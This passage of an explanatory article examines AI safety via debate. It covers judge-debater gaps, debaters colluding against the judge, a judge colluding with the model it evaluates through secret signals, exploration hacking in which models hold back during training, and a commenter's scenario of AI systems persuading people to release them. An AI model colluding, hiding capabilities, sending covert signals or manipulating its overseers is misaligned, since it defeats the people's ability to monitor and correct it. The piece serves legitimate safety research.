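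Debate may also present judges with questions that people have never considered. When UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, posted a version of the safety case online, a commenter worried that people might answer such questions in confusion or need a great deal of time for philosophical reasoning. Geoffrey Irving, a co-author, broadly agreed and proposed a protocol that reports uncertainty when a debate strays too far from questions that people usually judge well. That would make debate safer, but less useful on the questions where people most need help.

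Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument of this kind. Their sketch is most useful as a list of what researchers would have to establish. Having equally capable debaters would not be enough to satisfy either row of the table.

### Simulating the gap with the judge

Researchers can produce equally capable debaters today, but they can't yet observe people judging AI systems far more capable than themselves. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety plans, calls this the core difficulty in designing debate experiments and discusses the two usual substitutes for such observations.

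Hiding information from the judge makes it clear what the debaters know that the judge doesn't, but leaves out differences in reasoning and persuasion. Using a weaker language model as the judge captures more of these differences, but the model may be too weak to follow the arguments at all, which would make the training signal very noisy. The gap between two language models may also be unlike the gap between a person and a superhuman AI.

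Choosing tasks of the right difficulty is also a problem. Debate has nothing to add on tasks easy enough for ordinary human feedback to work, and training can't get started on tasks too hard for today's models to debate well.

The August 2026 experiments created the gap between debaters and judge by using a weaker model as the judge, rather than by hiding information from it. The judge and the debaters came from similar model families with similar training data, so they may have had more in common than people and advanced AI would. The researchers reply that companies may well use each generation of AI to judge the next, which would make the resemblance realistic. But the last judge in such a chain still has to be accountable to people at some point.

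### Debaters who cooperate against the judge

Equally skilled debaters might agree not to expose each other. If both notice a flaw in a research plan and neither mentions it, the judge sees a balanced debate and cannot tell that anything is missing.

The usual reply is that debate is zero-sum. Kovařík and Carey point out that without zero-sum rewards, the debaters would have an incentive to collaborate, possibly at the expense of accuracy. When Alice receives r and Bob receives 1 − r, Bob gets less reward if he keeps quiet about a flaw that would have won him the debate.

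This works only if each debater tries to maximize the reward for its own role. The two rewards add up to 1 whatever the judge decides, so copies that share a goal outside the game lose no total reward by cooperating. Training discourages this cooperation because it rewards each turn separately. If Bob ever exposes the flaw, training makes him more likely to do so again.

One commenter on UK AISI's post suggested a more extreme version, in which the debaters, the model simulating the judge, or all three together might persuade people to release them. The commenter also doubted that superhuman debaters would settle on explaining difficult truths when they could compete to manipulate the judge. One of the safety case's authors replied that honesty has a better chance when a debate narrows to smaller and smaller claims, because a debater can then lose over a single inconsistency and can't bury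 it among other arguments. The author conceded that the debaters might persuade people to abandon the safeguards, and was unsure whether training would favour honesty.

An AI judge could also collude with the model that it is judging. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* suggests several defences:

- Developers can use a judge from the previous generation that they already trust.
- They can test whether the judge has the strategic ability and awareness of its situation that collusion requires.
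- They can plant realistic examples of bad behaviour and check that the judge reports them.
- They can reword the model's output and remove irrelevant details before the judge sees it, making secret signals harder to send.

Tests with planted examples help expose a judge that protects a particular bad behaviour, because the judge has to overlook that behaviour nearly every time. If it reported even half the cases, training would probably still discourage the behaviour. But the judge could pass the tests if it and the model used a signal that the planted examples didn't contain.

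These defences address a judge that knows about a problem but stays silent. They don't help an honest judge when the debaters have hidden the problem from it.

### Debaters who hold back during training

Training can reinforce only what a model tries. A model might therefore avoid certain arguments that would succeed so that training never makes them more common, perhaps to keep people from learning about them. Researchers call this exploration hacking. Self-play doesn't prevent it, since both copies can hold back in the same way and still look evenly matched.

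Buhl and colleagues want "exploration guarantees", or evidence that the debaters aren't passing up large rewards. They admit that nobody knows how to get robust ones, but propose some starting points. Developers could sample many answers from a trusted model and pick the best to estimate how much improvement training should produce. They could also study the trained model's internal workings for signs that training stopped too early.

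Another proposal is to keep Alice fixed and give Bob extra training against her. If her reward barely falls, Bob has found no strong reply that the original training missed, which is some evidence that she wasn't holding back. Her reward could also barely fall because Bob is holding back, so the test depends on Bob trying to win.

Brown, Kirch and colleagues wanted to create models that deliberately hold back in debates only on some topics, which would give researchers known cases of holding back for testing such methods. They designed one experiment to isolate the judge's influence and another to come closer to full training.

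The August 2026 study offers a milder test, in which the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers. Training gradually taught her to ignore the instruction and solve the problems. But an instruction is easier to overcome than a deliberate strategy. Alice presumably gave enough correct answers for training to reinforce them, which an exploration-hacking model would avoid doing. When the researchers used the weakened judge, they also told Bob to mislead it. Training never stopped him from inventing errors, because the judge kept believing them.

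A commenter on UK AISI's post objected to the safety case, arguing that complete exploration guarantees may be almost as hard to achieve as alignment itself. An AI might know a long password that people could check but that training would never discover by chance. The commenter argued that a complete solution would have to get the AI to reveal the password, and so would amount to making it share anything it knows that people can verify. The commenter also expected debaters to keep improving with more training, which would leave developers unsure when the debaters' play was good enough.

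Buhl and colleagues think that looking for missed rewards is at least a better-defined task than looking for hidden motives. That seems right for limited cases, where a developer has some independent idea of how well the model could perform. But it doesn't resolve the password example, where the developer would have no reason to suspect that a higher reward was available.

### Learning what the judge will accept

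Even debaters who try their best have to learn which arguments work on a particular judge. The optimal-play theorems assume they already know this. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who must learn it from the judge's verdicts and never see the correct answers.

In one of their examples, the same yes-or-no question is repeated. Each time, the proposer picks an answer and one of two supporting arguments. If it picks the right argument, the judge reaches the correct verdict whatever the opponent says; otherwise, the opponent's reply decides the verdict. The proposer has no information about which argument is right, so it keeps any combination that wins and drops any that loses.

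If the opponent always gives the reply that favours the proposer, a wrong answer backed by the wrong argument wins every time, so the proposer never learns to abandon it. The proposer starts with that combination a quarter of the time, so it makes at least T/4 mistakes on average over T rounds. If the opponent always resists, the proposer makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average, however many rounds there are.

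An opponent that only minimises its worst-case losses has no reason to resist, because against a perfect proposer it loses every round anyway. Lechner and colleagues therefore suggest minimising regret, which counts only the losses a debater could have avoided. They prove that

mistakes ≤ proposer's regret + opponent's regret

so if both debaters keep their regret low, the proposer makes few mistakes.

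Even this doesn't always work. In another constructed example, opposed debaters who minimise their worst-case regret can be wrong on half the questions, while cooperating debaters are wrong at most once. Lechner and colleagues conclude that training cooperative debaters deserves more attention. But their cooperating debaters share the goal of finding the correct answer, and debate sets AI systems against each other largely because developers can't count on the systems having that goal.

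Their results on unreliable judges are more worrying. They construct problems on which cooperating debaters make at most d mistakes when the judge is reliable. If the judge gives k wrong verdicts, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to k × d. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answers afterwards, k wrong labels add only about k mistakes in the long run. Debaters who see only verdicts can't tell which ones to distrust, so one wrong verdict can mislead them on several later questions.

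These are worst-case examples, and learning from real judges may be easier. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out during training, but these examples are still a reason to test that assumption rather than rely on it.
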